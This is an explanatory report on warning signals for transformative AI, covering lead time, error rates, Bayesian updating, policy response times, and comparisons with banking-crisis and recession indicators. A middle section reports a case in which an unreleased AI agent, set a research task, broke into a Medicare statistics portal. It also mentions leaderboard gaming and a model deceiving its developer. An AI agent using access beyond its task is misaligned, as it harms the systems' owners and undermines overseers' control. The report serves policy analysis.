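# Early and late warning signals for transformative AI: lead time, reliability and when to act

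## What an indicator is and what lead time means

Early warning of transformative AI means using observable signs to judge whether artificial intelligence (AI) is about to change society broadly and permanently. Governments, AI companies and independent forecasters watch many indicators, including the computing power used to train AI systems, the money behind it, scores on tests of ability, the share of AI research that AI systems carry out, and statistics on jobs and productivity. Some of these indicators move years before any large change in society but leave much doubt about whether that change will follow. Others come close to proof but may arrive when little time remains to act.

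Writers on business strategy use the term "weak signals" for early, incomplete and ambiguous indications of change. *Tacit Signal Infrastructure* (2026) traces this usage to work by Ansoff in 1975. Research in that tradition suggests that organisations may overlook such signals, or fail to act on them, when they clash with existing assumptions and routines. Weather forecasters also have to interpret ambiguous signals, though with far more data, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

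### Signals, lead time and errors

A warning is about a future event that matters. An indicator is something observable that changes the probability of that event. A signal occurs when an indicator crosses the level at which an observer takes notice, and lead time is the time from the signal to the event.

In the US National Weather Service's *Hurricane and Tropical Storm Watches, Warnings, Advisories and Outlooks*, for example, a hurricane watch means that sustained winds of 74 mph or more are possible in an area, and a hurricane warning means that they are expected. Forecasters issue the watch 48 hours before they anticipate tropical-storm-force winds, and the warning 36 hours before. The storm forecast is the indicator, and the watch and the warning are two signals taken from it. The warning is more certain but gives 12 hours less lead time.

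Both lead times end at the arrival of tropical-storm winds, which begin at 39 mph. The hurricane itself does the worst damage, but preparing may be unsafe once the weaker winds start. A lead time therefore depends on the event chosen as its endpoint, and a sensible choice is the moment when useful action stops being possible. Decision-makers never have the full lead time to act, because some of it passes before they learn of the signal (the reporting delay) and some is needed to make the response work (the response time).

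How far to trust a signal is a separate matter from how early it comes. A guide to checking forecasts from CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, works through an invented year of daily rain forecasts:

| | Rain fell | No rain fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of rain | 82 | 38 | 120 |
| Forecast of no rain | 23 | 222 | 245 |
| Total | 105 | 260 | 365 |

The hit rate is the share of events that the signal preceded, here 82 of 105 wet days, or 78%. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without the event in which the signal appeared anyway, here 38 of 260 dry days, or 15%. It is easy to confuse with the false-alarm ratio, the share of rain forecasts that turned out wrong, here 38 of 120, or 32%. The two figures can differ greatly when the event is rare.

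The base rate is the probability of the event before anyone considers the signal. The forecast-verification glossary of NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency, takes it from the overall distribution of observations. In the rain example, it rained on 105 of 365 days, so the base rate is 29%. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, and it measures how strongly the signal should change belief. A ratio of 1 means the signal should not change belief at all. The ratio for these forecasts is about 5.3, so a forecast of rain is about 5.3 times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one.

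Neither error rate means much alone. CAWCR notes that forecasters can raise their hit rate by predicting rain more often, and lower their false-alarm rate by predicting it less often. Overall accuracy can also mislead. The invented forecaster was right on 83% of days, but someone who never forecast rain would have been right on 71%. For a very rare event, never forecasting it would be almost perfectly accurate.

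### What counts as transformative AI

For AI, the event itself takes some work to define. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, start with practically irreversible change, which no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources it has by then. Electricity is one of their examples, because trying to eliminate it now would very likely kill a catastrophic number of people. They then distinguish three levels of change by how broadly it affects different parts of life and how extreme it is.

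*Narrowly transformative AI* could bring practically irreversible change mainly within one domain, such as warfare or education, as nuclear weapons did in war. *Transformative AI* could bring such change broadly enough to affect most important aspects of life and society, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. *Radically transformative AI* could bring practically irreversible change that is equally broad and also extreme enough to radically change the measures of human progress and well-being, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

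Under the working definition, taken from the middle level, transformative AI is AI that brings practically irreversible change broad enough to affect most important aspects of life and society. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone classify a technology by its *potential* to bring such change, because nobody can be certain in advance that it will. This report instead uses the change itself as the event, because a lead time has to end at something that happens. Other writers require a larger change. Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definition, one of the first, requires a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, which belongs to the radical level. A signal that came five years before change at the middle level might come twenty years before change at the radical level.

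There is a further ambiguity, in the stage at which one counts AI as having arrived. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, separate three stages:

- Capability existence is the first time a system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that built it.
- Operational deployment is the point at which widely used products and workflows include that ability.
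- The onset of societal transformation is the point at which the ability begins to have measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

Transformative AI, as defined above, belongs to the last of these, but many forecasts are about the first. So a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

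The same signal can therefore be early for one event and late for another. Suppose (the dates are invented) that in 2028 a company builds a system that can do most office work, firms adopt it widely in 2031, and productivity and employment figures move in 2036. An independent test that reveals the ability in 2029 comes a year after the capability, two years before wide deployment and seven years before the transformation.

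How long the gaps between stages will be is unknown. In US manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. But software spreads faster than wiring. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues draw on both cases and warn against assuming that the historical gaps will hold, since sufficiently capable AI systems might help with their own deployment. User numbers are weak evidence that the gaps will be shorter, because signing up for a chatbot takes much less effort than reorganising a factory around a new source of power.

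Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone propose a pervasive rise in economic productivity as the sign for recognising their middle level, but the electricity case also shows a difficulty with this sign. The rise is a good way to confirm that the change has come, but it gives little or no lead time as a warning because it is part of the change.

### Bayes' rule and two invented signals

Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the two error rates to give the probability of the event once the signal has appeared. Write $b$ for the base rate, $h$ for the hit rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate:

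$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{signal}) = \frac{hb}{hb + f(1-b)}$$

The numerator counts the cases with both the signal and the event, and the denominator counts every case with the signal, including false alarms. For the rain forecasts, the formula gives 68%, which matches the table, where it rained after 82 of the 120 forecasts of rain.

Suppose the base rate of transformative AI within some fixed period is 20%. This figure and the error rates that follow are invented. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 200 contain the event and 800 do not.

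Suppose an event occurs in 200 of 1,000 possible futures, and an early signal of it has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. The signal appears in 140 of the 200 futures with the event and in 240 of the 800 without it. Seeing the signal therefore raises the probability of the event from 20% to about 37% (140 of 380).

A late signal has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. It appears in 190 futures with the event and 16 without, so the event occurs in about 92% of the futures where the signal appears (190 out of 206).

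The likelihood ratios, 2.3 and 47.5, give the same answers with less arithmetic. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 2.3 gives odds of about 0.58, which is a probability of 37%. Multiplying by 47.5 gives odds of about 11.9, which is a probability of 92%.

The absence of a signal is also evidence. If the period passes without the early signal, the probability of the event falls to about 10%, and without the late signal it falls to about 1%. The 1% figure applies only once enough time has passed for the late signal to appear. Nobody should expect to see that signal years before the event, so its absence then is little evidence against the event.

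If the base rate were 2% instead of 20%, the early signal would raise the probability only to about 5%, and the late signal, which seems nearly conclusive, only to about 49%. Two observers can therefore agree on how strong a signal is and still reach very different probabilities because they started with very different base rates. This is a problem for transformative AI because it has not happened yet, and nobody can calculate its base rate, or any signal's hit rate, from past cases.

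### Why early signals tend to be less reliable

An early signal usually comes when several uncertain steps remain. When work starts on a very large data centre, for example, five things must still happen for it to lead to transformative AI: the builders must finish it, a developer must train a system in it, the system must turn out as able as the developer hoped, firms must put it to work, and that work must change society broadly. If each step has a 0.8 probability of succeeding once the previous one has, the chance of completing all five is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. When only the last step remains, the chance is 80%.

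The remaining steps also make up the lead time. If each took a year, the observer could have five years' notice with a 33% chance that the event follows, or one year's notice with an 80% chance. No signal along that chain would give five years' notice at 80%. Every step that can fail can turn an early signal into a false alarm. The hit rate can also fall, because the event may come by a route that bypasses the signal, such as a better training method that needs no giant data centre.

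This arithmetic assumes that each step has an independent 20% chance of failure. A long chain weakens a signal only to the extent that each step adds new uncertainty. If all five steps depended on one question, such as whether more computing power continues to produce more able systems, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance of completing the chain could be nearly 80% from the start.

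A known mechanism can remove much of that doubt, at least on a small scale. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports experiments on small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The signal, an internal change known to precede a particular ability, made it possible to forecast when the ability would emerge, with a lead time of about 15% of a training run. The forecast ranges contained the true time in 39 of 40 test cases. The signal gave no false alarms in 33 runs designed to provoke them, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. A simpler version of the signal failed in all ten runs of a setting where the internal change was useful to the task in its own right. The paper does not claim that the method works for the largest models, and an ability emerging in a small network is very different from a change in society.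 Its rule of reporting lead time and false alarms together would also be a good one for warning signals of transformative AI.

### When the late signal is the worse one

The pattern has exceptions in both directions. A late signal may come close to the event and still be hidden from outsiders. AI systems that speed up AI research could produce rapid gains inside a company before much reaches the market, and Sarma and colleagues point out that the best data on this, such as internal productivity measures, belong to the companies. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes an extreme version, a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI has only modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off very rapid self-improvement. Forethought is not convinced by the case for concentrating on this path, because technology rarely advances in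 large jumps and present systems already seem close to the kinds that could transform parts of society. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do allow that radical change could come without a smaller transformation first to serve as a warning.

Secrecy does harm mainly by making the absence of a signal much less informative. If half the appearances of the invented late signal stayed hidden, its hit rate would fall from 95% to 47.5%. An observer who saw the signal could still be about 86% sure of the event, but one who didn't would have to put the probability at about 12%, instead of the 1% justified under full visibility.

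Late signals can also be measured badly. In a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced software developers worked 19% more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A survey of those developers would have wrongly found that AI was speeding up their work.

Gaming can also make an indicator less reliable, because a measure that people have reason to push up gradually stops measuring what it did, a regularity known as Goodhart's law. For example, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the model it released. If gaming raised the false-alarm rate of the invented late signal from 2% to 20%, the probability after seeing the signal would drop from 92% to about 54%.

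Some early indicators are physical constraints. Training a large model takes chips, buildings and electricity, and a company cannot get these in a week. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power as a highly robust signal and add that computing power is necessary but not sufficient for capability. Such an indicator has a very high hit rate but also a high false-alarm rate. With invented values of 99% and 60%, and the same 20% base rate, its presence would raise the probability of the event only to about 29%, while its absence would cut it to less than 1%. It is therefore much more useful for ruling the event out for a while than for predicting it. Even this works only while the constraint holds, and more efficient training methods, which companies may not publish, can reduce the computing power that a given ability requires.

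## How much warning a response needs

Whether a signal comes early enough depends on what the observer plans to do in response. A month's notice may be plenty for a company that only has to stop a training run, but it is of little use to a legislature that has to pass a law. It therefore makes sense to start with the response, work out how long it takes, and look for a signal that comes at least that long before the event.

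### Working backwards

Once the decision-maker has learned of a signal, the response time covers three steps: the decision-maker has to choose a response, somebody has to build whatever it requires (a team, a law, a secure building), and the finished thing has to take effect. Write $L$ for the lead time, $D$ for the reporting delay and $R$ for the response time. The usable lead time is

$$U = L - D - R$$

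and if it is negative, the response comes too late.

Suppose a signal appears 18 months before the event and the decision-maker hears of it 3 months later, leaving 15 months to respond. A one-month response would be in place with 14 months to spare, but a two-year response would be 9 months late. With the same reporting delay, the two-year response needs a signal at least 27 months ahead. Faster reporting alone wouldn't be enough, because even if the decision-maker heard of the 18-month signal instantly, the response would be 6 months late. If no earlier signal is available, someone has to do part of the deciding or building before the signal appears.

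Nobody will know a lead time this precisely. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to be anything from 6 to 30 months, so that the average is still 18. A one-year response, which needs 15 months including the reporting delay, would come too late 37.5% of the time, even though it needs less than the average lead time. A two-year response would come too late 87.5% of the time.

These shares apply only when the signal appears. If it precedes 70% of events, as the hypothetical early signal in the previous section does, and its lead time is independent of whether it appears, the one-year response would be ready for about 44% of events.

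### Reporting delay in the Medicare case

A case from Australia shows that a government may not be notified of an AI incident until almost three months after it happens. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an unreleased AI agent to research medical spending as part of an internal evaluation, and the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* dates the access to 18 June and OpenAI's notice to the government to 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

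The breach was hardly a sign that AI was about to transform society. But evidence about what unreleased systems can do has to travel the same route, from a company's internal records to a government. Emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out day by day, show where the time went:

- About 54 days passed before OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, by 12 August, during a review of billions of evaluation and training runs.
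- Another 29 days passed before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- The email lay unread for almost 36 hours.
- Eight more days passed before the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the breach, on 19 September.

(These counts use Australian time, in which the breach fell on 19 June. The usual figure of 84 days starts from the US date.)

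The government also took time to understand the breach after hearing of it. According to AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, it was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September, 12 days after the email.

Some of the delay came from doubt about the signal. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to anyone, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports. He now thinks it better to pass on partial information. Staff at the receiving end checked the inbox only once a day, and it tended to attract hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. If companies report earlier, more of their reports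 will turn out to be false alarms, and officials who receive many of these may read the next message more slowly.

Legal deadlines would have shortened only part of the delay, because they run from when the company becomes aware of an incident. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). A European Union code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm (The Next Web, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). A 72-hour limit running from 12 August would have brought the Medicare email forward by about 26 days, but would not have shortened the first 54 days of the delay.

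A reporting deadline also helps only if it covers the incident. The Illinois definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Based on the published facts, the Medicare breach probably would not have qualified. The evidence that matters most for early warning, such as an internal assessment of what a new system could do, is reported on a slower schedule. Every three months, large developers in Illinois must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company that finished an assessment the day after filing could wait almost three months to report it.

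Better monitoring can shorten the time it takes to detect an incident, which reporting deadlines do not affect. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm for unintended contact with the internet. The company told New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is a single case, as described by the company itself. Kwon also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, in which case the government would have had no warning, however quickly it could respond.

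### How long real responses take

A company pausing its own training run is about as fast as a response can be. The company controls the computers, needs no new law and has nothing to build, so it spends almost all of the response time deciding. Services Australia's response to the email was similar. Its staff read the message on 11 September, spent four days checking that the weakness was real, and took the portal offline on the evening of the day they confirmed it.

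A pause can also allow time for a slower response. In the example above, a nine-month pause would let the two-year response arrive just in time, but only if the pause delays the event itself. It may not do so if competitors continue training.

The Illinois law is one of the slower responses. The state's General Assembly passed the bill on 29 May 2026, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, and the governor signed it on 6 July. Yearly independent audits of large AI developers start only on 1 January 2028, almost 18 months after the signature, not counting the time legislators spent drafting and debating the bill. But a developer that first becomes large enough to be covered after that date will have only 90 days before its audit duty begins. Most of the 18 months is for setting up the system, which the state has to do only once.

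Deciding what to build can take as long as building it. An Australian Senate committee published its final report on adopting AI in November 2024, and the Australian Government (2026) tabled its response to the recommendations 16 months later, on 1 April 2026. Anything the government chose to build would take more time.

Setting up a team that can test AI systems seems to need an intermediate amount of warning. Australia's AI Safety Institute launched in early 2026, and by July Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, was saying it was staffed and already testing the most powerful models. He was speaking for the government that set it up, and the months from launch to July don't include the time between the decision to create the institute and its launch. Agencies also may not call on a team once it exists. Services Australia had not brought the institute into the Medicare case when a minister's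 adviser asked about it, nine days after OpenAI's email.

| Response | Period counted | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the Medicare portal offline | From reading the email to switching off | 4 days | Information Age |
| Extending Illinois audits to a newly large developer, once the system exists | From qualifying to the start of the duty | 90 days | Morrison Foerster |
| Starting an evaluation team in Australia | From launch to testing leading models | Up to about 6 months | Charlton |
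| Replying to a Senate inquiry on AI | From final report to reply | About 16 months | Australian Government |
| Introducing AI audits in Illinois | From signature to the start of the duty | About 18 months | Morrison Foerster |
| Publishing how developers protect model weights, under the same law | From signature to deadline | About 18 months | Morrison Foerster |
| Preparing enhanced unemployment insurance and retraining | From starting work to readiness | Years (an estimate) | Sarma and colleagues |

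The periods start and stop at different points, so the table supports only rough comparisons. Two rows are especially weak. The Illinois deadline is for publishing a description of how a company protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who steals them can use to run it). Putting that protection in place could take more or less time. The last row is a judgement with no dated case behind it, although much depends on it.

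### Which evidence each policy should wait for

Responses differ so much in speed that there is little reason for all of them to wait for the same signal. Sarma and colleagues propose that security policy should follow demonstrated capability, economic adjustment should follow observed economic effects, and support for research should depend on neither.

In security, a single working system may be enough to cause harm. A model that can help somebody design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not a company sells it. Governments therefore need to test systems before release, which requires access to the systems and staff who know how to test them. Sarma and colleagues also recommend that security planners assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because they judge that being caught unprepared would be far worse than building testing capacity too early. They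 caution, however, that whether a new ability favours attackers depends on practical obstacles as well as on what a model does in a test.

Research programmes, specialist training and computing infrastructure take years to pay off. Stopping and restarting them whenever a forecast changes would waste much of the money, so Sarma and colleagues favour funding them continuously. These responses take so long that most signals would come too late to help.

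It is harder to say how much warning economic adjustment needs. Job losses, wage changes and productivity figures are more reliable guides to policy than forecasts of what AI might do, and they let a government match its response to the size of the problem. But they appear only after the harm has started, so a response that waits for job losses has no lead time for the first people who lose their jobs.

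Sarma and colleagues recognise that their approach assumes disruption spread over years, and they make an exception for setting up the programmes needed to respond to it. Money for better unemployment insurance, places on retraining courses and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs all require "years of legislative and administrative work". A government should therefore prepare these programmes in advance and wait for observed effects only before activating them.

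How much this exception matters depends on how fast the jobs go. Suppose that jobs disappear at a steady rate and that official figures reveal this after 3 months. One government then needs two years to build its support system, while another has built it already and needs 3 months to switch it on. With these invented figures, the share of displaced workers who lose their jobs after support has begun is:

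| Period over which the jobs disappear | System built after the signal | System built beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 78% | 95% |
| 5 years | 55% | 90% |
| 2 years | 0% | 75% |

Preparing early makes a modest difference if the jobs disappear over ten years, but if they disappear over two, a government that waits will have nothing ready until all of them are gone. The exception therefore matters most in fast scenarios, where observed effects work least well as a trigger for action.

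The argument is weakest in its claim that the machinery takes years. Sarma and colleagues cite no example, and language models did the primary drafting of their review, with researchers directing, checking and revising the text. The Illinois and Australian dates at least make the claim plausible, since a rule for a small number of AI companies needed 18 months after signature. Legislatures can move much faster in an emergency, especially when they only have to raise payments that an existing system already makes, but the exception already covers cases where such a system exists.

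It is less clear which systems to build. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AI quickly automated a wide range of office work, comparable new jobs might not appear in time. Retraining places would then do little good, but a system for paying people would be useful whether or not new jobs appeared. Preparing too early also uses money and attention, and more of both is wasted if the preparation turns out to be for the wrong problem.

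### Which work to do early

The philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, calls this difficulty nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or how best to deal with it. Ord is writing about risks to humanity's survival or long-term future, but the reasoning applies to any distant event. All else being equal, an hour of work is therefore worth more later. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may learn at the end that another problem mattered more, or that other researchers would have solved this one anyway.

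Ord then gives four reasons why all else is often not equal:

- A change of direction is worth more the earlier it comes, because less effort goes the wrong way.
- Lasting improvements in skill or organisation pay off for longer if people make them early.
- Some work produces more workers or money later. An hour spent recruiting others to a cause could, he suggests, yield a hundred hours of their work.
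- Some tasks consist of stages that have to follow one another, as the storeys of a skyscraper do, and extra people cannot make up for a late start.

He concludes that people should start by building general-purpose resources and working out which direction to take, and leave most work on specific problems until the threat is closer. He roughly estimates that specific research done early could be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later, while early work that produces growth or sets a better course could be ten times as valuable. He allows some specific research early on, chiefly to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts of it deserve attention.

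These estimates depend on Ord's inference that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away. He based it on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers. Sarma and colleagues report that some leaders of AI companies now expect such systems within one to four years.

A shorter horizon weakens both sides of his argument. Nearsightedness matters less because a closer threat is easier to see, and growth matters less because it has less time to compound. Money earning 3% a year above inflation more than doubles in 30 years but gains only about 16% in five.

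The need to do some things in sequence does not shrink in the same way. Ord was least sure of this factor, and the business examples he knew of took a couple of years at most. A two-year sequence hardly affects when to start if the event might be thirty years off, but it leaves only one year for reporting and deciding if the event might be three years off. Laws, secure facilities and benefit systems all have stages that must be done in order. On a short horizon, that is a reason to start them before there is a clear signal, even at some risk of building the wrong thing.

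Ord's later essay *Broad Timelines* argues that the evidence is too thin to say when AI will begin to transform the world, and that people should plan a portfolio of work with that uncertainty in mind, rather than settle on one horizon first. A government could, for instance, pass a law now to set up a payment system, and decide the size of the payments once it can see who is losing work. Passing the law would take much longer than setting the amount, and the law would be useful under many forecasts, whereas the right amount depends on facts that will become clearer.

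## How to score an indicator when past cases exist

A response that takes two years needs a signal more than two years ahead. For events that have happened many times, such as recessions and banking crises, an analyst can check past cases to see whether an indicator gives that much warning. The analyst defines the event and how far ahead a signal should come, counts the hits and false alarms, and then repeats the count for different signal settings and lead times.

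### Fixing the event, the window and the threshold

The first step is harder than it sounds, as recessions show. The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, describes a recession as a broad decline in output, employment, income and sales. It calls the popular definition, two consecutive quarters of falling GDP (gross domestic product, a country's total output), a misconception. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, dates recessions. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, the committee looks for the month in which a variety of economic indicators peak before a significant decline.

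The two definitions of a recession can disagree. Figures published in the summer of 2022 showed US GDP falling for two quarters in a row, but the committee did not declare a recession. A later revision turned the second fall into a small rise. On the original figures, a warning issued in 2021 would have been a hit under the popular rule and a false alarm under the committee's definition.

The analyst also has to set a window, the period within which the event must follow the signal. Without one, every recession warning eventually comes true. A longer window makes the test easier to pass by luck. According to the NBER, US expansions since 1945 have lasted 64.2 months on average. In an expansion of that length, a signal that came on at random would have about a 37% chance of being right with a two-year window (24 of 64.2 months) and about a 19% chance with a one-year window.

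Most indicators are numbers that rise and fall, and they become signals only when someone picks a threshold. Suppose an analyst has readings from 10 periods that preceded an event and 40 ordinary periods (all invented), and tries three thresholds:

| Threshold | Hits | False alarms | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 of 10 | 2 of 40 | 40% | 5% | 8 |
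| Middle | 7 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 70% | 20% | 3.5 |
| Low | 9 of 10 | 20 of 40 | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots an indicator's hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis trace the name to the analysis of radar signals in the Second World War in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*. A useless indicator produces a diagonal line, because lowering its threshold raises both rates equally. A perfect indicator has a threshold that catches every event with no false alarms.

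The area under the curve sums this up in one number, from 0.5 for a useless indicator to 1 for a perfect one. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen reading from before an event is higher than a randomly chosen ordinary reading. Joining the invented points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.81. (An indicator that falls before events scores below 0.5, and a score near zero is then as informative as one near 1.)

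With few events, the curve has only a few steps. *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann) plots one for the United Kingdom, which had banking crises in 1991 and 2007. The indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap, the amount by which credit as a share of GDP exceeds its long-run trend. A threshold of 9 percentage points catches both crises. Raising it reduces false alarms, but above 11.5 the indicator misses the 2007 crisis and the hit rate drops to 50%. Lowering it below 9 only adds false alarms.

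Which threshold to use depends on what the two errors cost. Drehmann and Juselius (2012), in *Improving EWIs for banking crises* (EWIs are early warning indicators), work this out for a policymaker who can make banks hold extra capital. Write $p$ for the base rate of a crisis, $C$ for its cost, $R$ for the cost of the precaution and $e$ for the share of the crisis cost that the precaution avoids. The best threshold is where the slope of the ROC curve equals

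$$\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{R}{eC-R}$$

With a base rate of 5%, a crisis that costs 100 and a precaution that costs 5 and halves the damage, this comes to about 2.1. The policymaker should keep lowering the threshold only while doing so adds at least 2.1 percentage points of hits for each point of false alarms. In the invented table, moving from the high threshold to the middle one adds only 2 points of hits for each point of false alarms, so the high threshold is better. If the precaution cost 4 instead of 5, the required slope would fall to about 1.7 and the middle threshold would be better.

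Nobody knows the costs of banking policy precisely. Drehmann and Juselius cite simulations in which realistic values for these costs can justify focusing almost entirely on missed crises or almost entirely on false alarms. They therefore compare indicators by the area under the curve, which needs no assumption about costs.

### Banking crises at different lead times

Drehmann and Juselius ask for good timing and stability as well as a good area under the curve. Signals must come early enough to act on, because banks have a year to comply with a higher capital requirement, data arrive late, and officials like to watch a trend before they act. The draft gives the minimum lead time as one and a half to two years in one place and one year in another. It also sets a maximum of five years, because booms are popular and a policy that curbs one too early may lose political support. Signals must also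 be stable, because officials have little to act on if an indicator keeps switching between warning and no warning, or if its warning fades as the crisis approaches.

They tested four indicators on quarterly data from 27 economies, mostly starting in 1980. The data covered 25 banking crises. They calculated the trend at each date only from data up to that date, since officials at the time could not have used later figures, and left out the two years after the start of each crisis. All four indicators looked useful when a signal counted as correct if a crisis followed at any point within five years. The credit-to-GDP gap scored 0.93, the debt service ratio (the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments) 0.91, the property price gap (how far property prices exceed their trend) 0.80, and even GDP growth 0.75.

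They then scored each quarter before a crisis separately. The debt service ratio scored close to 0.9 one quarter ahead, but its score declined steadily at longer lead times and was no better than chance five years ahead. The credit gap stayed around 0.80, with a high of 0.84 in the second year before a crisis and a low of 0.75 in the fifth. GDP growth was almost useless, apart from a tendency to fall in the last two quarters, and its apparent success had come from the five-year window.

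The 2012 paper is an unfinished draft, but the abstract of the journal version, Drehmann and Juselius (2014), in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, reaches the same conclusion about the two best indicators: the credit gap does better at long horizons and the debt service ratio at short ones. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis put the changeover at about two years, using 26 countries from 1980 to 2012. Aldasoro and colleagues repeated the exercise with a later sample and lead times of up to 12 quarters. The areas under the curve for three of their indicators were:

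| Quarters before the crisis | Credit-to-GDP gap | Debt service ratio | Property price gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 12 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The first two columns are not statistically distinguishable. The property column shows an unstable signal. Prices tend to run far above trend about two years before a crisis and then slow down or fall, so an official watching them would see the warning disappear as the danger grew.

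Scoring each quarter separately also avoids a flaw in the more usual way of counting. To choose thresholds, Aldasoro and colleagues count a crisis as predicted if the signal appeared in any of the 12 quarters before it, but they count false alarms as a share of ordinary quarters. A meaningless signal that came on at random in 10% of quarters would "predict" 72% of crises, because it would have 12 chances at each one, but its false-alarm rate would be only 10%. Real indicators move slowly, which gives them fewer separate chances. If the same meaningless signal came on in three-year spells, it would "predict" only about 19% of crises, which is still nearly double its false-alarm rate. Hit rates from a long window therefore overstate how well even a slow-moving indicator predicts crises.

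With that caution, the thresholds show roughly how good the best indicators are. A credit gap of 9 points or more preceded 80% of 30 crises, with a false-alarm rate of about 21%. A debt service ratio 1.8 points above its long-run average preceded 68% of 28 crises, with a false-alarm rate of about 15%. Some of the credit gap's false alarms were early rather than wrong, because it tends to signal five to seven years ahead and the window is only three years long. Those signals might still be useful to an official who needs a long time to respond.

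Aldasoro and colleagues also warn against reading a hit rate as the probability of a crisis. Even when two thirds of crises followed a signal, only about half of the signals in their sample led to a crisis within three years. (Bayes' rule, described earlier, gives the general relation.)

Combining indicators cut the false-alarm rate from about 15% to about 8% and barely changed the hit rate. The combined signal required a high debt service ratio, plus a property boom at some point in the previous three years. The three-year window was needed because requiring both at once would have switched the signal off late in the boom.

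All these results rest on few crises. Only 19 had data for every main indicator, and 12 of those were part of the global financial crisis that began in 2007, so they are closer to one event in 12 countries than to 12 separate tests. The three papers share an author, Mathias Drehmann, and much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent studies.

### An early and a late recession signal

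Recessions have two well-known warning signals, one early and one late. The early one is an inverted yield curve. Investors usually earn more for lending to the US government for ten years than for three months. The curve inverts when the three-month rate is higher, typically because the central bank has raised short-term rates and investors expect it to cut them again when the economy weakens. Inversions have usually come about six to eighteen months before a recession.

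The late signal is the Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 as a trigger for automatic payments to households. It signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous 12 months. This usually happens about three months after a recession begins, so the rule's lead time is negative when measured against the start of the recession. It can still be useful, because most of the job losses usually come after the signal and the NBER committee is slower. The committee took a year to announce that the economy had peaked in December 2007.

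Up to 2022, the early signal, an inverted yield curve, had preceded all eight US recessions since the late 1960s. The usual list of false alarms had one entry, in 1966, when the economy slowed without a recession. But eight hits out of eight are statistically compatible with a true hit rate as low as about 69%. One of the eight was probably luck, since the 2019 inversion can't have predicted the pandemic that caused the 2020 recession. The Sahm rule, applied to past data, had identified every recession since 1970 with no clear false alarm.

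The yield curve inverted in the autumn of 2022 and stayed inverted almost continuously until late 2024. The unemployment figures for July 2024 triggered the Sahm rule, with its measure reaching 0.53 percentage points. Sahm said at the time that she did not think a recession had started, because part of the rise in unemployment came from more people looking for work rather than from lost jobs.

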